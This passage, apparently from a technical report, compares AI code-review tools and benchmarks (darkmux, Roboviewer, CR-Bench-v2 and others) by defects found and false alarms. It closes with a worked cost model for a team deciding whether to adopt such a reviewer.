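Nohl's *Beyond Fable* also reports that dividing the work changes the output. Several models reviewed a whole financial application for security flaws, first with one prompt and then with several narrower ones. Findings rose from 12 to 17 for Gemma 4 26B on a 32 GB MacBook, and from 22 to 43 for Claude Opus 4.6 in the cloud. These are raw counts, so false alarms may account for some of the increase.

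### What happened in daily use

The 32 GB Mac could not reliably run the full darkmux pipeline. It kept loading and unloading models, and sometimes a whole review hung. The developer moved the second pass to GPT-5.1, a hosted model, so the figures from daily use don't describe a fully local system. In the earlier test, the second pass had taken about 25 seconds per report, or roughly 37 minutes per pull request.

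In daily use, the pipeline confirmed about 6.6 findings per pull request, compared with 2.1 from Gemini Code Assist. In a later check against what developers had fixed, about 65% of the pipeline's findings counted as real. If that share applies throughout, the pipeline produced about 4.3 real findings and 2.3 false alarms per pull request.

The two reviewers shared only about 5% of their combined findings. The pipeline found more logic and data-handling errors, while Gemini found more missing null checks and more mismatches between code and tests. The bundles never included test files, so the pipeline couldn't have found those mismatches. The developer kept both reviewers, although the project's goal was to replace one with the other.

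### Thirty-one defects in one pull request

*Roboviewer* is another open-source reviewer that works with any model that can call tools. It gives each item on a checklist, such as "runtime behaviour", to a separate agent that can read and search the repository. A final pass rejects weak findings. Its developer measured it on one pull request of 32 files and 3,903 lines, for an album feature in the Nextcloud iPhone app, using a list of 31 known defects that came from checking the code by hand.

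| Model | Checklist items | Defects found | Findings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Lightning 30B | 8 | 2 | 4–15% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3 | 12 | 12–20% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 8 | 15 | 8–30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 22 | 2–21% |

The lower figure in the last column is the share of findings that the developer has shown to be wrong. The upper figure adds those that nobody has checked yet. Nemotron has the lowest upper figure, but 36 of its 48 findings were only that some file had no tests, which was correct but nearly useless. A low false-alarm rate therefore doesn't indicate a good review unless the reviewer also finds defects.

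Muse Glimmer did far better here than the local model did in the first darkmux tests. This may be partly because its agents could read the repository and because the count includes everything a setup found over several runs. The defects may also have been easier to find. All 31 were in one change, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would do on another.

Fifteen of the 31 defects are on the list because one model reported them and the developer confirmed them, which gives that model an advantage. Opus ran without the final pass that rejects findings. The published sample run of Muse Glimmer used a hosted service, so it doesn't show how fast the model would run on a workstation or how well a compressed version would review code.

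Measurements like these are useful for finding failures. If a setup misses six serious bugs in nearly every attempt, a team has reason not to rely on it, and anyone with similar hardware could also run into problems such as runaway reasoning or too little memory. Successes are harder to generalise because one developer chose the changes, adjusted the system to them and decided which findings were right. Neither account gives a detection rate that another team should expect.

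### Whether more context helps

OpenAI ran a more controlled test with a much larger model. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, had people rate review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 found many important problems when it saw only the diff, but it also raised many false alarms. It found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could also access the repository and run code. Training the model specifically for review improved the results further.

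That supports the darkmux developer's view that the diff alone is not enough. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and it added repository access and code execution together, so the benefit of each is unclear. The local model also wandered through the repository, which suggests that a small model may use the same tools less effectively.

Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, found instead that models scored lower when given more context. Eight models reviewed 100 pull requests. The score rewarded finding problems that human reviewers had raised and penalised invented ones. Given the diff and a short summary of the main changes, the models found 21 to 31% of those problems. All eight scored lower when the prompt also included excerpts of surrounding code and outlines of the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.190 to 0.122.

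Kumar recommends using the diff alone, but the experiment is too narrow to support a general rule. The added material only lengthened the prompt from about 2,000 tokens to 2,500, and the models couldn't retrieve anything else, whereas OpenAI's reviewer could look up what it needed. The darkmux program also selected the extra code in advance, but it did so separately for each changed function. Whether extra code helps may therefore depend on whether it provides information needed to assess the change.

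*AACR-Bench* (2026) identifies irrelevant retrieved code as an important cause of wrong comments. Some tools try to limit how much irrelevant code the model sees by using fixed rules. InfoQ's *Alibaba Open Sources OpenCodeReview for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) describes one in which an ordinary program selects files, bundles them and matches them to review rules before the model starts. A team can test how the added code affects reviews of its own changes by running the same model with the diff alone, with selected code, and with free access to the repository.

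### Known defects in 174 pull requests

The best evidence on models that fit on a workstation comes from *CR-Bench-v2*, by Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026). They traced each bug in SWE-bench Verified back to the pull request that introduced it, which gave them 174 pull requests with one known defect each. The reviewers saw the diff, title and description, but couldn't run code or open other files.

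In one setup, the model wrote its review in a single pass. In the other, it wrote a review, then reread the diff and the review with instructions to look for bugs it had missed. Three language models judged whether any comment identified the known defect and whether each comment was useful. The defect columns show the average of the three judges' results, and the last column shows the range across judges.

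| Reviewer | Defects found, one pass | Defects found, with self-review | Useful comments, with self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 34–87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 39–92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 42–98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 80–99% |

Gemma 4 31B with self-review found about one known defect in five. The interval is 14–25% with the strictest judge and 18–30% with the most generous. Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although on average the judges considered 78% of its comments useful.

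Self-review helped every model, the small ones about as much as the large ones. The self-review prompt instructs the model to look for more findings and keep doubtful ones, unlike darkmux's second pass, which rejects findings. The setups with and without self-review used different instructions for the first review, so the extra pass may not explain the whole gain.

GPT-5.2 wrote about 1,600 comments in the self-review setup, or about nine per pull request. A developer would have had to read about 28 comments for each known defect found. Many of the others may have been worthwhile, but the judges disagreed too much for their ratings to show how many. One judge rated 8% of Gemma's comments worthless, while another rated 61% of the same comments worthless.

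Three experts who labelled 60 of GPT-5.2's comments also disagreed, with any two of them giving the same label 48 to 75% of the time. Every pull request in the set has a known defect, so the results don't show how many false alarms these reviewers would raise on correct changes. The bugs are public, so some models may have memorised them during training.

### Whether acting on the review fixes the code

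A review comment can identify a problem and still lead to a bad fix. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) checked for this with tests built from 234 comments by human reviewers. The tests fail on the original pull request and pass once someone has addressed the comment. For each of 184 pull requests, a coding agent revised the code to follow an automated review, and the researchers then ran the tests.

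| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | All tests passed | Tests of behaviour passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% | 38.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% | 38.1% |

Together, the four reviewers led to fixes for 41.5% of the human comments. Human reviews score 100% only because Zhang and colleagues dropped every comment that the coding agent couldn't act on.

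The overall ranking is less informative than it seems because only 42 of the 234 tests run the code and check what it does. The other 192 inspect the source text, so they can reject a reasonable fix that differs from the one the human wanted. On the 42 tests of behaviour, Codex did as well as Claude Code with a quarter as many comments. That is too few tests to show that the two are equally good, but writing more comments brought no clear advantage.

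The low scores don't mean the other comments were wrong. Two annotators read 92 comments on six of the pull requests and judged 84% useful. As in the darkmux comparison, different reviewers mostly noticed different problems.

A team can use the same method to test a local reviewer on the team's own past pull requests. The team should also run the coding agent without any review, because the agent may fix some of the problems unprompted.

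### Training a small model to write review comments

Rewards for review comments are harder to define than rewards for verdicts, because no test can check written advice. In *CRScore++*, Kapadnis, Naik and Rosé (2025) built a reward from a model's assessment and the output of linters, which flag suspicious patterns in code without running it. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

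First, GPT-4o-mini reviewed about 21,000 Python changes using the linters' output, and the small models learned to imitate its reviews. The small models then wrote 20 reviews for each of 5,000 changes, and GPT-4o-mini scored them, again using the linters' output. Direct preference optimization made the small models more likely to write the reviews with high scores. Kapadnis and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but the linters only inform GPT-4o-mini's score, so the reward is less verifiable than a test result.

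| 7B model, Python changes | Covers the important points | Relevant | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| With linter output in the prompt | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| After imitation | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| After preference training | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Trained on human comments instead | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

The 3B model improved almost as much. Both models kept most of the gain on Java and JavaScript, which they hadn't seen in this training. The human comments came from public code reviews, where many remarks are vague or belong to a longer conversation, so a team's own old review comments may not make good training data.

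But GPT-4o-mini also gave the scores in the table, and the small models had learned to write what it rates highly. Nobody counted the bugs that their reviews found. Preference training also made the reviews less concise, so readers might have to read more text for each real problem.

*Teaching NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to route code reviews* (Lau and Flores, 2026) describes a small model that CodeRabbit, which sells a review service, trained only to choose the settings for each review. The model doesn't look for bugs. CodeRabbit reports that after supervised fine-tuning and RLVR, its model's choices matched those of a stronger model 80.7% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the GPT model it was meant to replace.

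### A worked decision

Suppose a team merges 40 changes a week and estimates from its bug reports that about 15% of them, or six, contain a serious defect. A developer takes 10 minutes to check each review comment. The team is willing to spend two hours a week on false alarms, so it can accept 12 a week, or 0.3 per change.

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether a comment is worth showing:

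```
value = P(correct) × cost saved
      − cost of checking
      − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

The last item covers harm beyond the time spent checking, such as developers starting to ignore the reviewer. Without it, the calculation gives the minimum that a caught defect must save for the reviewer to be worth using. The figures below are per week.

| Reviewer | Serious defects caught | False alarms | Time spent checking | Each catch must save |
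|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: finds 20%, 0.3 false alarms per change | 1.2 | 12 | 2.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| B: finds 20%, 2.3 false alarms per change | 1.2 | 92 | 15.5 hours | 12.9 hours |
| C: finds 10%, 0.1 false alarms per change | 0.6 | 4 | 0.8 hours | 1.3 hours |

The 20% is close to Gemma 4 31B's result with self-review, and the 2.3 false alarms are the estimate for darkmux in daily use. B raises almost eight times as many false alarms as the team's limit allows. The table counts only serious defects, so B could still be worthwhile if its other comments were valuable.

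The choice between A and C depends on how much time the team saves by catching a defect. If each catch saves four hours, A saves the team 2.6 hours a week and C saves 1.6. If each catch saves an hour and a half, A loses time and C roughly breaks even. Trębacz and colleagues chose to catch fewer defects in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer.

Before switching a reviewer on, the team should measure both rates on its own code. To measure detection, it can trace past bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs and run the reviewer on those changes. If the reviewer finds 12 of 60 defects, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 12 to 32%; if it finds 6 of 30, the interval is 10 to 37%. The team should exclude defects that its tests or linters already catch, since the reviewer adds nothing there.

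To measure the false alarm rate, a team can run the reviewer for two weeks, or about 80 changes, without showing its comments to the authors, while two people check every comment under rules written in advance. If false alarms occurred independently, seeing no more than about 14 would make the team reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.3 per change. In practice, a few long reviews often contain many of the false alarms, so it is safer to calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole changes.

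The trial should also record how long reviews take. At 37 minutes per change, as in the darkmux test, 40 changes a week would keep the machine busy for about 25 hours. Overnight runs could handle that load, but if developers submit 15 changes in one afternoon, the last review arrives more than nine hours later. Repeated comments are another problem, because Roboviewer keeps no record between runs and reports a dismissed finding again every time the author updates the change.

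If the results are good enough, the reviewer's comments should be advisory and should not block merges. A reviewer that finds 20% of serious defects misses 4.8 of the six each week. Among the changes in which it finds no real defect, about 12% still have one, compared with 15% of all changes, so people need to review those changes as carefully as before.

The team should repeat the test on known defects whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the program that selects the code. In daily use, the team can track the share of comments that lead to a code change, which was 52.7% for OpenAI's reviewer. If false alarms stay above 12 a week, the team can raise the threshold for showing a comment or switch the reviewer off.
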